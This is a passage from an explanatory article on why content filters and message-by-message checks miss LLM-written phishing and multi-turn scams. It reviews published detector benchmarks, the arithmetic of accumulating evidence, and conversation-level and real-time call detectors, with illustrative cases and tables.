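| XGBoost (writing style) | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

PhishingV3 scored nearly the same on phishing from five of the models but almost zero on phishing from DeepSeek. SecureNet caught only 7.4% of the DeepSeek phishing, while the XGBoost detector caught 87.8%. But XGBoost's MCC was only 0.20, so it must also have flagged a large share of the harmless mail.

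Fixed signatures fail partly because language models phrase the same request differently. About 37% of GPT's phishing emails told the reader directly to go to a web page, compared with 84% of Gemini's. A scammer who switches models, perhaps only because another is cheaper, may change the detection rate without trying to.

ScamLLM has the highest average score in the table, but it was also the detector whose performance collapsed on the free rewrites. Evidently, a detector can do well on messages from several generators and still fail when messages are rewritten in different ways.

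### Does retraining solve the problem?

The obvious remedy is to train classifiers on newer mail, and several teams report excellent results. When Eskandarian and colleagues trained on a mixture of human-written and LLM-written emails, accuracy on a similar mixture was 96% to 99%. Their own model has 4.5 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), a small fraction of ModernBERT's total, and checks the same mail in about a sixth of the time. It could plausibly run on a phone or an ordinary mail server. Afane and colleagues found that adding LLM-written examples to the training data raised one simple classifier's accuracy on rewritten phishing by almost 13 points, to 94.4%.

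These results are good evidence that LLM-written phishing isn't inherently undetectable, but weaker evidence about how well classifiers will detect future phishing. In the mixed-data experiment, the training and test emails came from the same pool, so the classifier had already been trained on writing from every model in the test. A fairer test would leave one model out of the training data and measure how well the classifier performs on that model's emails. Afane and colleagues' retraining test had a further weakness, since it contained only phishing. A classifier that had simply become more likely to flag any email would also have improved.

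Better preprocessing is another remedy. Kulal and colleagues added steps to correct misspellings and split run-together words before classification. They then attacked the classifiers with software that makes tiny changes to the text, such as "acc0unt l0cked". In one such attack on a logistic regression model, the version with ordinary preprocessing missed 423 altered emails and detected only 16% of them after its usual text cleaning. The version with the extra steps initially missed 431 altered emails, but detected 94% of them after spelling correction.

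The spelling correction does help against a common trick. However, the attacking software targeted only the classifier, and the correction was applied afterwards. A scammer who could test drafts against the whole system might find changes that survive the correction. Spelling correction also wouldn't help against a fluent rewrite, because it would have no misspellings to fix.

The same team did test two generators that were absent from its training data, GPT-4o and Llama 3. Its best model, a small neural network, caught all 88 of their phishing emails. The claim needs this kind of test, but this one included no legitimate mail, so it measured recall but not false alarms. The researchers had also asked for emails that impersonate well-known brands and contain misleading links, then picked the 88 from about 300 because they looked like realistic phishing. It is also unclear whether the extra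 preprocessing was responsible for the result. A different classifier caught all 88 without it but only 92% with it, and another fell from 93% to 47% when it was added.

In *Phish-Master* (2025), a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, reached an F1 of 99.9% on a test that mixed legitimate mail with phishing the researchers had generated using an LLM. But the same model caught only 12 of 100 phishing emails that a security company had collected from real businesses. A logistic regression model caught 48 of the 100, but about seven in ten of its alarms were false. The paper is inconsistent about whether the training data included LLM-written mail, so it is unclear whether the 99.9% shows that the model can handle text from a source it has never seen.

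A likely cause of such gaps is that classifiers detect where the emails came from. The logistic regression model in *Phish-Master* relied partly on a marker that a bulk-mailing program had left in the text. The legitimate emails in that study's tests came from Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, and Kulal and colleagues also used Enron mail. A classifier that separates recent phishing from office email written 25 years ago may partly be learning to tell the two periods apart.

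Two detectors that had done very well in their developers' tests did poorly in the benchmark. The XGBoost detector, from the Teesside project, measures 47 features of writing style, including commands such as "click" and the complexity of sentences. It was 96% accurate on a small collection in which GPT-4 wrote all the phishing, which would correspond to an MCC of about 0.92 on an evenly balanced test. Its MCC never exceeded 0.23 across the six generators in the table. The developers of the T5 detector reported that it identified 98.96% of LLM-written phishing, according to Eskandarian and colleagues. In the benchmark it did worse than chance on three of the six generators. Its MCC was only 0.08 on human-written mail, so LLM authorship can't explain most of its poor performance.

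Neither result proves the original figures wrong, because both detectors may work well on the mail they were built for. An organisation that retrained one on its own messages could also get much better results than the benchmark got with the released version. But a buyer should want to see a score on mail from a different source.

The strongest argument that content detection can work on newly written messages comes from classifiers that look for intent. Nahmias and colleagues, whose work Eskandarian and colleagues summarise, asked several language models a fixed set of questions about each email, based on persuasion techniques common in social engineering. They then fed the answers to an ordinary classifier. Its training data contained only traditional phishing and harmless mail, yet it reached an F1 of 91% on a test with 333 LLM-written emails aimed at particular people. This is fair evidence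 that the method transfers to LLM-written phishing.

This approach requires someone to write good questions, and putting them to several large models for every email takes far more computing than running a small classifier. The benchmark's finding about persuasion is also a reason for some caution, because harmless mail is taking on the same tone. Questions about what the sender wants the reader to do may remain more reliable than questions about tone, since a scammer can soften a request for a password but can't omit it.

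### What scammers still reuse

A scammer can easily write a new text, but the scam still needs somewhere to send the victim and a way to collect the money. Those are harder to replace, and signatures work on them just as they did on identical texts. *Phish-Master* examined SpamAssassin's reports on 500 test emails and found that most of the penalties came from bad IP addresses (the network addresses of the sending machines), phishing links and faulty headers, none of which depend on the wording of the email's body.

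If the 100,000 differently worded texts in the earlier example lead to only 20 web domains, with 5,000 texts for each, the filter can count reports by domain. Each domain gets its ten reports and goes on the blocklist after about 1,000 texts, so about 20,000 texts get through and the filter blocks about 80,000. The scammer can avoid this by using 100 domains for 1,000 texts each. But every new domain costs money, takes some effort to register, and starts with no reputation, which many filters treat as mildly suspicious.

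A signature is therefore more useful when the thing it matches is harder to replace. Phone numbers are fairly cheap, and a caller can often display a false one, so blocking a number may affect an innocent owner. Accounts on messaging apps are harder to replace than their price suggests, because a scammer who loses one may also lose contact with every victim in the middle of a conversation. Taking over a real person's account avoids part of this problem, because the account already has a history of legitimate use.

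Bank accounts are harder to get. Somebody has to pass the bank's identity checks, so criminals recruit or trick people into lending their accounts. They then have a reason to use each account for several victims before the bank closes it, so a single confirmed report can protect anyone else the scammer directs there.

Anyone can create a cryptocurrency wallet for free in seconds, and a scammer can give every victim a different address, so a blocklist of individual addresses would fail in the same way as a blocklist of individual texts. However, the scammer usually has to combine the money before spending it, and most cryptocurrencies record transfers publicly. Investigators can in effect use the pattern of payments as the signature, by following transfers from many victims to a shared collecting wallet. An exchange can then refuse transfers to any address that feeds that wallet.

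Links and payment details tend to appear late in a conversational scam, as they did in Joan's case. If an earlier victim had reported the trading app's domain, the browser on Joan's phone could have blocked the link, even though the preceding weeks of messages had gone only to her.

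## Why does checking each message separately miss a scam spread over many?

Signatures fail because the wording is new, but checking messages one at a time can miss a scam even if the checker understands every message perfectly. A careful analyst who read only Joan's first text, about tennis, would let it through, because people do text wrong numbers. The analyst would also let through the apology, the chat about knees and the remark about an uncle who trades gold, if each were read alone. The sign of fraud is that one stranger sent all of these, in that order, before asking for £15,000.

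In *PreScam*, Sun, Ma and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 11,573 scam conversations from reports that victims and targets sent to the Better Business Bureau, a North American consumer organisation. They note that the first contact often looks ambiguous, and sometimes the first exchange after it does too.

### How weak evidence adds up

The arithmetic of a naive Bayes classifier also works for a conversation, with whole messages in place of words. For each message, an ideal reader works out how much more likely it would be in a scam than in a harmless conversation, given everything the two people have already written. This factor is the message's likelihood ratio. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

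log-odds of a scam after n messages = log(prior odds) + Σ log [ P(mᵢ | scam, m₁ … mᵢ₋₁) / P(mᵢ | harmless, m₁ … mᵢ₋₁) ]

The prior odds are the odds of a scam before the first message, mᵢ is the i-th message, and the sum runs over all n messages.

Suppose that one new contact in 1,000 is a scammer, so the prior odds are 1 to 999, and that each message is 1.5 times as likely to appear in a scam as in a harmless chat.

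| Messages read | Odds multiplied by | Probability of a scam |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.10% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.15% |
| 5 | 7.6 | 0.75% |
| 10 | 58 | 5.5% |
| 17 | 985 | 49.7% |
| 18 | 1,478 | 59.7% |
| 25 | 25,251 | 96.2% |

A filter that checks each message separately restarts at odds of 1 to 999 that it is dealing with a scam. It calculates a 0.15% chance for each of the 18 messages and never raises an alarm, although someone who had read them all would think a scam more likely than not.

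Making the filter more sensitive doesn't solve this. Suppose that 30% of scammers' messages ask about the recipient's work or money, and 20% of harmless messages do. Such a question has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. A filter that flagged every message containing one would flag a fifth of harmless messages. If one flagged message were enough to flag a conversation, the filter would flag about 98% of harmless 18-message conversations.

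The figure of 18 messages is optimistic because it assumes that every message contains such a question. Messages without one slightly lower the odds of a scam, because they make up 80% of an honest person's messages but only 70% of a scammer's. At the scammer's rate, it would take about 245 messages on average to reach even odds. A romance-baiting scammer who writes every day can easily send that many, but a fake bank official on a ten-minute call can't.

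The detectors in the next section try to keep this kind of running total. The one in *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) also checks single messages, but its conversation-level reasoning accounted for 94 of the 126 scams it caught.

### Messages differ in weight and depend on one another

Some messages in a scam are more revealing than others. In *Vishing-Tactics-Bench*, Lee, Sul and colleagues (2026) labelled the purpose of 35,340 scammer turns (a turn is one party's contribution to a conversation) in 5,645 synthetic Chinese scam calls. Only 1.4% of the turns told the victim to move money, and another 1.4% tried to keep the victim away from family, the bank or the police. Requests for information made up 31.5%, psychological pressure 27.0% and trust-building 23.7%, and the remaining 15.0% had no tactical purpose.

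These shares aren't likelihood ratios, because the collection has no harmless calls for comparison, and real couriers and banks also ask for information. The figure for money is low partly because only 6.4% of the calls reached a demand for it. Most of the others obtained personal details instead.

A single message can be stronger evidence of a scam than many weaker ones combined. If a demand to settle a tax bill with gift cards were 5,000 times as likely in a scam, it would raise the probability of a scam from 0.1% to 83%, and a message-by-message filter would catch it. But the filter would then have to act before the victim complied. The demand can also come without much warning. About 36% of the calls that reached a demand did so without first asking for personal information.

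Messages also depend on one another, which is why each ratio in the formula is conditional on the earlier messages. Suppose half of all scammers and a third of other people are effusive, and that effusive people are effusive in every message. The first effusive message multiplies the odds of a scam by 1.5. The next 17 add nothing, because anyone who was effusive once would continue to be. A program that multiplied the odds by 1.5 each time would put the probability of a scam at 60% for a person who is merely effusive, when the right answer is still 0.15%.

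Earlier messages can also make a later one more suspicious. An investment tip from an old friend is hardly evidence of fraud, but the same tip is much stronger evidence when it comes from someone who texted a wrong number three weeks ago and soon suggested moving to another app.

Some experimental evidence suggests that order matters. Lee and colleagues built a simple model that ignored the words of a call and predicted what would come next from only the tactic of the current turn. It predicted whether the next turn would contain a demand for money with an average precision of 0.39, compared with about 0.02 for random guessing. (Average precision is high when a model ranks the real cases above the others.) The score fell to 0.19 when the model relied on another program's guesses about the tactics.

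A message's position in the conversation also helps to show how close a scam is to its final stage, such as a request for payment. Sun and colleagues tested how well different models could rank the turns of a scam by that closeness. A classifier that knew only how many rounds had passed scored 77.6 out of 100, while four large language models that read the conversation so far scored between 63.3 and 69.9. The comparison favours the classifier because it was trained on other conversations in the same collection and the language models were not. Still, a filter that receives each message on its own has no access to the number of rounds.

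Some signals appear only across several messages. *Making Sense of Scams* (Mao, Keung and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely the two people in real scam dialogues matched each other. In this preliminary evaluation, they kept matching in vocabulary and sentence structure as the scam attempt approached, but their meanings and their understanding of the situation diverged. Measuring that divergence requires both people's messages over some length of time.

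Even the messages next to a payment request can be harmless. *An analysis of scam baiting calls* (2023) examined calls in which people posed as victims to waste scammers' time. Every type of scam in the study included small talk, often close to the payment instructions, where the scammer most needs the victim's trust. In some transcripts, the scammer and the baiter already knew each other from earlier calls, so even a complete recording of one call left out part of the scam.

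### A test of three moderation tools

Gressel and colleagues tested message-by-message checking on romance-baiting scams. They used Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective API, three tools that AI companies offer developers for detecting harmful text. Each tool judged every turn separately, and a conversation counted as flagged if the tool flagged any turn in it.

The researchers could not ethically send real victims' chats to outside companies, so they used GPT-4.1 to generate 250 romance-baiting dialogues. Each covered seven days, with 30 to 50 turns a day, and followed tactics from a scammer's playbook, such as flattery, invented hardships, hints of wealth and talk of a shared future. The researchers also used GPT-4.1 to check that the dialogues contained the required tactics, and three experts reviewed a random 40% of the dialogues. For comparison, the team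 generated 250 dialogues each of tax scams, online-shopping scams and ordinary chat.

| Dialogues flagged | Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI Moderation | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scam | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Online-shopping scam | 75.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Romance-baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chat | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

When the researchers read the flagged romance-baiting dialogues behind the 18.8% figure, they found that every alarm was a mistake. In one, OpenAI's tool had classified an affectionate joke about the other person's awkwardness as harassment. By their count, the rate of true detections was 0% for all three tools. They counted an alarm as false if the flagged message was innocent, even though the conversation was a scam. This is sensible here because no one would learn from a harassment warning that their savings were at risk.

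Long conversations also give a filter of this kind more chances to raise a false alarm. Each dialogue had between 210 and 350 turns. If its errors were independent, OpenAI's tool would have had to misjudge only about one turn in 1,000 to 1,700 to flag 18.8% of the dialogues. The extra turns did not make the tool any better at recognising the scam.

Llama Guard did well on the tax scams because they were short and full of threats and urgency. Single messages in them, like the demand for gift cards, were strong evidence of a scam and matched one of the tool's categories, such as non-violent crime. The online-shopping scams were also fairly explicit because they centred on a supposed overpayment that the victim had to return. The romance-baiting dialogues were friendly and supportive throughout, so their messages rarely matched any category, and the few matches were false alarms.

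The other two tools, OpenAI's and Google's, failed on the tax scams as well. They were built mainly to detect toxic and harmful speech, which a polite scam doesn't contain, so their failures are little evidence about the effect of reading messages separately. Only Llama Guard's results allow a fair comparison between the types of scam.

Even for Llama Guard, the test doesn't prove that checking each message separately caused the failure. The romance-baiting dialogues covered only the first contact and the trust-building, and stopped before anyone was pressed for money, which Llama Guard might have flagged. The researchers also didn't report giving it a whole dialogue at once. Even then, it might still have found nothing, because its categories describe harmful content and a week of kind messages isn't harmful in itself. The test does show that a tool can catch one kind of scam almost every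 time and completely miss another kind during the weeks when a warning would be most useful.

### How the scammer responds to doubts

A scam conversation also changes in response to the victim. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams*, had eight language models play scammers and their targets, pairing every model with every other and with itself. The resulting 18,648 dialogues were in English and Chinese, covered ten types of fraud, and ran for at most ten turns each.

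The simulated scams tended to escalate in a similar way. The scammer first established some authority, often by posing as a professional with convincing procedures. It then narrowed the target's choices by adding deadlines or warning of losses, and asked for gradually larger commitments. Targets often delayed when put under time pressure and tried to verify claims of authority independently.

In one published example, Grok 4 plays an investment adviser and Llama 3.1 405B plays the target. The target asks for reviews from other investors. The adviser talks about encryption, mentions a client who made a large profit and suggests a small test investment. The target asks to contact existing clients, and the adviser says privacy rules forbid it but the testimonials have been verified internally. When the target asks about trying the system with less money, the adviser welcomes a modest first deposit.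 The target agrees, and the simulation ends as a success for the scammer after seven turns.

A genuine investment firm could have sent any of those replies, since it would also encrypt its data and protect its clients' names. The pattern is suspicious because the target asked for outside confirmation twice and never got any. A filter that checks one reply at a time can't detect this, because it doesn't process the target's messages. The target's caution even helped the scam, because the request for proof became a reason to make a small payment.

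The scammer succeeded in 4.1% of the simulated Chinese dialogues and 5.4% of the English ones, while the target recognised the fraud in 37.9% and 32.6%. Another 29.6% of the Chinese dialogues and 41.3% of the English ones ended without a result, after more than nine turns on average. Most of these probably reached the ten-turn limit, so it is unclear how they would have ended. All the other dialogues broke down, mainly because a model's safety rules stopped them.

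Yuan and colleagues warn against reading the success rates as estimates for real scams. The targets were models playing a generic ordinary user, and they left out OpenAI's GPT models because those models refused from the first turn to play the scammer.

The evidence for escalation is also less precise than the number of dialogues suggests. The study reports that 78% of English dialogues and 51% of Chinese ones involved creating urgency. But software assigned each dialogue a single topic, and the researchers then linked each topic to several tactics, so the percentages can't show at which turn a tactic appeared. The turn-by-turn statistics measure how targets responded to scammers' tactics, so the main evidence of how scammers responded to targets' doubts is the dialogues themselves, such as the investment example.

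In *SoK*, the review that contains the ten-detector benchmark, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) used software to score several persuasion techniques in each of the scammer's first six malicious turns in simulated voice scams. Authority and liking were strong from the beginning. Reciprocity, in which the scammer offers help so that the victim feels obliged to cooperate, became noticeable around the third turn, with offers such as a transfer to a supervisor. Its score rose from 0.24 in the first turn to 0.61 in the sixth. Social proof, the suggestion that others are doing the same, also rose early and then levelled off.

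The techniques were also much stronger in these longer calls than in single-turn voice scams. Reciprocity, for example, had an average score of 0.85 in the longer calls and 0.25 in the single-turn scams. The researchers caution that the two sets came from different datasets and that their text was generated in different ways, so the comparison can't show that a longer conversation causes more persuasion. The rise over six turns also doesn't show that the scammer was adapting to the victim, since a fixed script could produce the same curve. Whatever the cause, a filter that checked only the first turn would miss much of the persuasion that came later.

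### When the conversation moves to another app

Scammers often prevent any one company from seeing the whole conversation by moving the victim to another app, as Mark did with Joan. The phone company had only the first texts, the app's operator couldn't read the weeks of chat that followed, and the bank had records of the payments but not of what led to them.

By the earlier arithmetic, 18 messages that are each 1.5 times as likely in a scam raise the probability of a scam from 1 in 1,000 to 60% if one platform sees them all. If the messages are split evenly between two platforms that start from that same prior, each platform reaches only 3.7%. Neither has reason to act, even if both follow their part of the conversation perfectly.

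In practice the loss is usually worse than in this even split. The second platform has no record that the two people met through a wrong number, so a later investment tip looks more like advice between friends. Unless the victim goes back and reports the scam, the first platform has no record of how the conversation ended and can't use the opening messages as a labelled example of how such scams begin.

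A request to switch apps is some evidence of a scam, but people switch apps for many innocent reasons. In the simulations by Yuan and colleagues, more than 80% of dialogues in both languages involved an attempt to move the target to a private channel. The one example of scammer instructions that the researchers published explicitly includes this move, so the result doesn't show that language models tend to use the tactic without being told to. The researchers based their scenarios on fraud cases described by China's Ministry of Public Security, so the tactic may well be common in real scams. The simulation also kept each dialogue in a single transcript, but a real platform wouldn't have the messages sent after the move.

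A bank that asks its customer what happened gets a second-hand account. Ma, Yanai and colleagues (2026) studied conversations between banks' fraud staff and customers in *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios*. Customers usually describe events from memory, in fragments and with gaps. Greetings and identity checks may take up the first few turns, so the detail that identifies the scam can emerge late in the call.

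The company whose AI model helps write the messages also sees only part of the scam. Gressel and colleagues point out that if a model handles only the friendly chat and an experienced human takes over for the extraction stage, the AI company may never see a warning sign. The company sees even less when a worker pastes in a few lines for translation.

Scammers don't have the same problem, because software like the conversation manager sold in Myanmar and the Philippines lets them keep track of a victim across platforms. Two platforms could in principle do something similar without exchanging messages if each shared only its estimate of how likely a scam is. They would first have to establish that an account on each belonged to the same person, and they couldn't simply multiply their estimates if both were based on the same habit, such as effusive writing. In Joan's case, only the scammers,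 Joan and her phone had access to the whole conversation.

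## How do detectors that follow a whole conversation work?

Software that could read every message on Joan's phone would still need a way to remember weeks of chat and a rule for when to warn her. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory*, by Adnan, Manjunath and Khare, describes a design with both. It has seven components, each built around a language model with its own instructions. A control program decides which components to run for each message and stores their results.

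### From message to warning

The first component reads only the sender's messages and looks for a link, phone number or email address. If it finds any, the next component lists them along with any company the sender claims to represent. It leaves out the recipient's details because the aim is to check the sender.

A verification component then looks up the company's official website and compares it with the contact details in the message. It also checks Google's information panel about the company, since the top search result may be a Wikipedia article or an app store. The system opens the link in its own browser instead of sending it to an outside page-reading service, because a phishing link can contain a code that identifies the recipient.

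A single-message detector receives these findings with the original message and labels the message as scam, spam or legitimate. When Adnan and colleagues tested this part on 1,210 text messages, it caught all 287 phishing messages. SmishX, the older detector they built on, caught 91.3% of the phishing messages with the same language model.

Once a conversation reaches three messages, another component starts to keep a running summary. It records who the sender claims to be and who the sender appears to be, and it rates the threat as none, low, medium or high. The rating determines when the system next checks the conversation: after five more messages at "none", three at "low", two at "medium" and one at "high". (This schedule comes from the paper's appendix. The main text gives two messages for "high".)

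At each check, a conversation-level detector combines the updated summary with the latest messages and the results of earlier contact checks. It then decides whether the conversation is leading to a scam. The system flags the conversation if either detector raises an alarm. The last component turns the evidence into short advice in the user's language. The analysis always runs in English, so the choice of language shouldn't change the verdict.

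In an invented example, Priya gets a text from Laura, who says she recruits for a parcel company called Halden Freight and asks whether Priya wants part-time work. Priya says yes, and Laura offers £180 a day for checking orders at home. When Priya asks about the hours, Laura says they are flexible but asks her not to ring the office, because the jobs aren't public yet. Priya agrees. Laura then sends a link to a registration page. When Priya asks about a contract, Laura says it will follow once Priya has paid a £90 deposit for equipment.

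| After message | What is new | What the system has on record | Threat | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £180 a day for simple work | A stranger claims to recruit for Halden Freight and offers unusually high pay | Low | Message 6 |
| 6 | Request not to ring the office | The recruiter also discourages contact with the company | Medium | Message 8 |
| 7 | Registration link | The link doesn't lead to the company's official website | Medium | Message 8 |
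| 8 | Priya's question about a contract | An unverified recruiter, an unofficial link and no contract so far | High | Message 9 |
| 9 | £90 deposit | The recruiter wants money before sending a contract | Scam | Warning |

Many firms use outside recruitment sites, so in this example the single-message detector lets the link through. The detector that follows the whole conversation records the mismatch and treats it as evidence against Laura when she asks for money two messages later. The system could then advise Priya not to pay and to ring Halden Freight on the number given on the company's website.

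### What the system caught

Adnan and colleagues tested the whole system on two collections. One, LoveFraud02, contains 83 real conversations between its compiler and romance fraudsters who posed as doctors, military officers, oil workers and the like. The team kept the requests for money but removed everything after a payment or the discovery of the fraud, which left a median of 469 turns per conversation. The system flagged all 83, at a median of turn 6 and an average of turn 9. The collection has no harmless conversations, so this result measures recall but not false alarms.

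The team assembled the other collection, ConScamBench-278, from 128 scams of eight types and 150 harmless conversations. Of the scams, 110 came from public sources such as scam reports and scambaiting forums, and ChatGPT wrote the other 18. Most of the harmless conversations came from existing research collections, but the team wrote 15 that looked suspicious, such as a colleague's genuine request for gift cards.

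The system caught 126 of the 128 scams and flagged 4 of the 150 harmless conversations, an accuracy of 97.8%. It missed a romance-baiting chat that never reached a request for money and a wrong-number exchange that ended soon after it began. All four false alarms were unusually long wrong-number chats. In a further test, the system flagged 5 of 76 harmless conversations that the team had written to begin like scams, including 2 of the 10 that began with a wrong number. The system therefore makes most of its mistakes on conversations that open like Joan's.

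Unaided people did much worse on a different set of 12 conversations. In one of the team's user studies, 100 participants correctly identified 73.5% of the scams and 49.5% of the harmless conversations, with "not sure" counted as a wrong answer.

The conversation-level detector was the first to raise the alarm in 94 of the 126 scams that the system caught, and the single-message detector was first in the other 32. That count understates how much depended on the conversation-level detector. When the researchers switched the single-message detector off, the system still caught all 126. They also removed other parts one at a time:

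| Version | Scams caught (of 128) | Harmless flagged (of 150) | Average turn of first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 126 | 4 | 5.2 |
| No contact verification | 126 | 10 | 5.0 |
| No running summary | 123 | 7 | 7.3 |
| Fixed schedule of checks | 124 | 3 | 6.4 |
| Conversation-level detector only | 126 | 3 | 5.1 |
| Single-message detector only | 32 | 1 | 8.2 |

Removing verification did not change the number of scams caught, but it raised false alarms from 4 to 10. Verification apparently helped mainly by clearing honest senders. The running summary and the adaptive schedule made alarms come one or two turns earlier. Most of the other differences involve only a few conversations and could be due to chance. On LoveFraud02, the single-message detector by itself caught only about 7% of the frauds, on average after more than 300 turns.

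The choice of language model affected how early the system raised an alarm more than how many scams it caught. The main tests used DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model with 671 billion parameters. With Qwen2.5-72B, which is about a ninth of the size, the system caught 96.9% of the scams in ConScamBench-278 and all but one of those in LoveFraud02. But its first alarm in LoveFraud02 came at turn 15 on average, compared with turn 9 for DeepSeek-V3.1.

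### Summary, full transcript or recent messages

A detector could do without a summary by rereading the entire conversation at every check. It would then have access to every detail, but the cost would grow quickly. Suppose a conversation has n messages of L tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word), and the detector checks it every d messages. If the summary and the latest messages together take up B tokens, the totals are roughly:

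tokens read when rereading everything ≈ L × n² / 2d

tokens read with a running summary ≈ B × n / d

With invented values of L = 20, d = 3 and B = 500, rereading a 30-message conversation takes about 3,000 tokens, and using a summary takes 5,000. At 450 messages, rereading takes 675,000 tokens and the summary takes 75,000. The two methods use the same number of tokens when n = 2B/L, which is 50 messages here.

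Adnan and colleagues found the same pattern in their data. They estimated that rereading would take an average of 2.12 million tokens per conversation in LoveFraud02, about 23 times as many as their summaries. In ConScamBench-278, where the median conversation had only 11 turns, the summaries took about twice as many tokens as rereading.

The researchers also argue that many transcripts are too long for a model to read at once. Leading models can now easily handle their longest transcript, which was about 58,000 tokens, so this argument applies mostly to small models.

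A detector can reduce processing even more simply by reading only the last few messages, but it then loses everything earlier. Priya's last two messages with Laura, for example, include the question about a contract and the request for a deposit, but not the instruction to avoid ringing the office. A summary can retain that instruction, but it can also omit a detail that seems unimportant at the time, such as the town where Laura says she works. The system then can't detect the inconsistency if she later names a different town.

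The team compared the three kinds of memory using the same language model:

| Method | ConScamBench scams caught (of 128) | Harmless flagged (of 150) | LoveFraud02 scams caught (of 83) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last six messages | 78 | 0 | 40 |
| Whole transcript, read once | 124 | 2 | 81 |
| Full system with running summary | 126 | 4 | 83 |

The whole transcript and the running summary gave the same accuracy on ConScamBench-278, so the reasons to prefer the summary are less computation and earlier warning. The classifier that read only the last six messages did poorly partly because the test showed it only the end of each conversation, whereas a real filter would check the latest six messages repeatedly as the chat went on. The full system raised at least half of its LoveFraud02 alarms by turn 6, when the last six messages were still the entire conversation.

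Removing the summary from the full system is a fairer test of its value. Without it, recall on LoveFraud02 fell from 100% to 95.2%, and the average first alarm moved from turn 9 to turn 14. The gain from the summary is useful, but much smaller than it appears from the table.

In the same paper, a version that replaced all the components with a single request to the same model caught 121 scams and flagged 10 harmless conversations. The whole-transcript classifier also made a single request, but it caught 124 scams and flagged only 2 harmless conversations. The paper doesn't explain the gap. The instructions may have differed, or one version may have checked the conversation more often, and either difference could affect such comparisons as much as the choice of memory.

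### Adding information about the victim

*Defending Against Social Engineering Attacks in the Age of LLMs* (Ai, Kumarage and colleagues, 2024) presents ConvoSentinel, an early conversation-level detector that focuses on what the other person asks for. It is designed for chats in which a supposed recruiter or academic contact tries to obtain sensitive information. It flags suspicious messages, compares them with a database of known attacks, and uses the results to judge the whole conversation.

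That approach works less well while an attacker is still building trust and has asked for nothing. *Personalized Attacks of Social Engineering in Multi-turn Conversations* (Kumarage, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) studies this stage using a simulator called SE-VSim. One language model plays a recruiter, journalist or funding agency, and another plays the target. The simulator produced 900 conversations in which the first model tried to obtain personal, financial or patent information, and 450 in which it did not. Each target had a personality based on one of the "Big Five" personality traits, such as agreeableness or conscientiousness.

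The attacker succeeded more often against targets with high agreeableness or conscientiousness. Kumarage and colleagues cite similar results from research on people, and suggest that conscientious people tend to follow what look like official procedures. But the targets here were models instructed to act out a trait, so the pattern may partly reflect how a model portrays a conscientious person.

The SE-OmniGuard detector takes the victim's personality into account. A control model gives separate tasks to smaller models. One checks whether the other person is exploiting the victim's known traits, and another identifies the persuasion tactics. The control model combines their outputs with a record of the information exchanged and gives a verdict.

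Tracking disclosures helps even if the detector has no information about personality. If Priya had already given Laura her date of birth and account number, a request for the security code her bank had just sent would be more dangerous than the same request on its own.

SE-OmniGuard classified 81.3% of the simulated conversations correctly, compared with 68.0% for an updated version of ConvoSentinel and 66.8% for an OpenAI model given one malicious and one harmless example. SE-OmniGuard and the OpenAI model both did better when the attacker had failed completely, because failed attackers tended to repeat blunt requests. Conversations were hardest to classify when the attacker had gained some trust but no sensitive information. The researchers attribute SE-OmniGuard's better results on these to its smaller models, each of which focuses on one aspect of the conversation.

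These scores compare whole systems, so they don't measure how much of the gain came from knowing the victim's personality. SE-OmniGuard also received each target's personality as input, whereas a real phone app would have to infer it from private messages, creating a profile that would be valuable to a scammer.

### Warning during a phone call

A caller posing as a bank official may get the money within minutes, so a detector has to judge a call while it is still going on. In *It Warned Me Just at the Right Moment*, Shen, Luo and colleagues (2025) had five language models read transcripts of Chinese calls and answer "fraud" or "safe" after every turn. In another version, the models could also answer "uncertain" and wait for more evidence. Shen, Luo and colleagues compared both versions with earlier results from models that had read each call only after it ended.

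The table shows the results for four of the models on artificial calls. The harmless ones were deliberately full of suspicious words.

| Model | Precision: two answers | Precision: "uncertain" allowed | Precision: after the call | Recall: two answers | Recall: "uncertain" allowed | Recall: after the call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| GLM4 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
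| Doubao | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| ERNIE | 0.70 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

Letting the detector answer "uncertain" reduced false alarms, but it also made the detector miss some scams and warn later. In one call, a scammer posed as a police officer investigating credit card fraud. The version without the "uncertain" option flagged the call at the 6th utterance, while the version with it waited until the 10th, when the scammer asked for the victim's identity card details. In a harmless call about rebooking a flight, the version without the option raised a false alarm at the 15th utterance because the agent mentioned a payment. The other version waited until the call ended, at the 28th, and correctly judged it safe.

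Each extra check is another chance to catch a scam, but also another chance of a false alarm, as with the moderation tools that judged every turn. On recordings of real calls, the two-answer version caught 98% to 100% of scams, compared with 72% to 96% for models that read the whole transcript afterwards. Its precision on those calls was at least 94%, so the many false alarms on the artificial calls were probably due largely to the suspicious wording of those calls.

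A detector can also work directly from sound. Vo, Dinh and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Warning Comes Too Late*, built StreamFraudNet, which divides a call into overlapping ten-second windows and gives each a fraud score. It produces the first score after ten seconds and a new one every two seconds. The researchers had labels only for whole calls, not for when the fraud began, so the program had to learn by itself which parts of a call were suspicious.

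StreamFraudNet's memory is a list of scores instead of a written summary. It combines them into a weighted average:

overall score = Σ e^(q·sᵢ) sᵢ / Σ e^(q·sᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the score of window i, and q is a number learned in training. If q is positive, high scores get more weight. Suppose nine windows of small talk score 0.1 and one demand for money scores 0.9. The ordinary average is only 0.18 because most of the windows are small talk, but with q = 5 the weighted average is 0.79.

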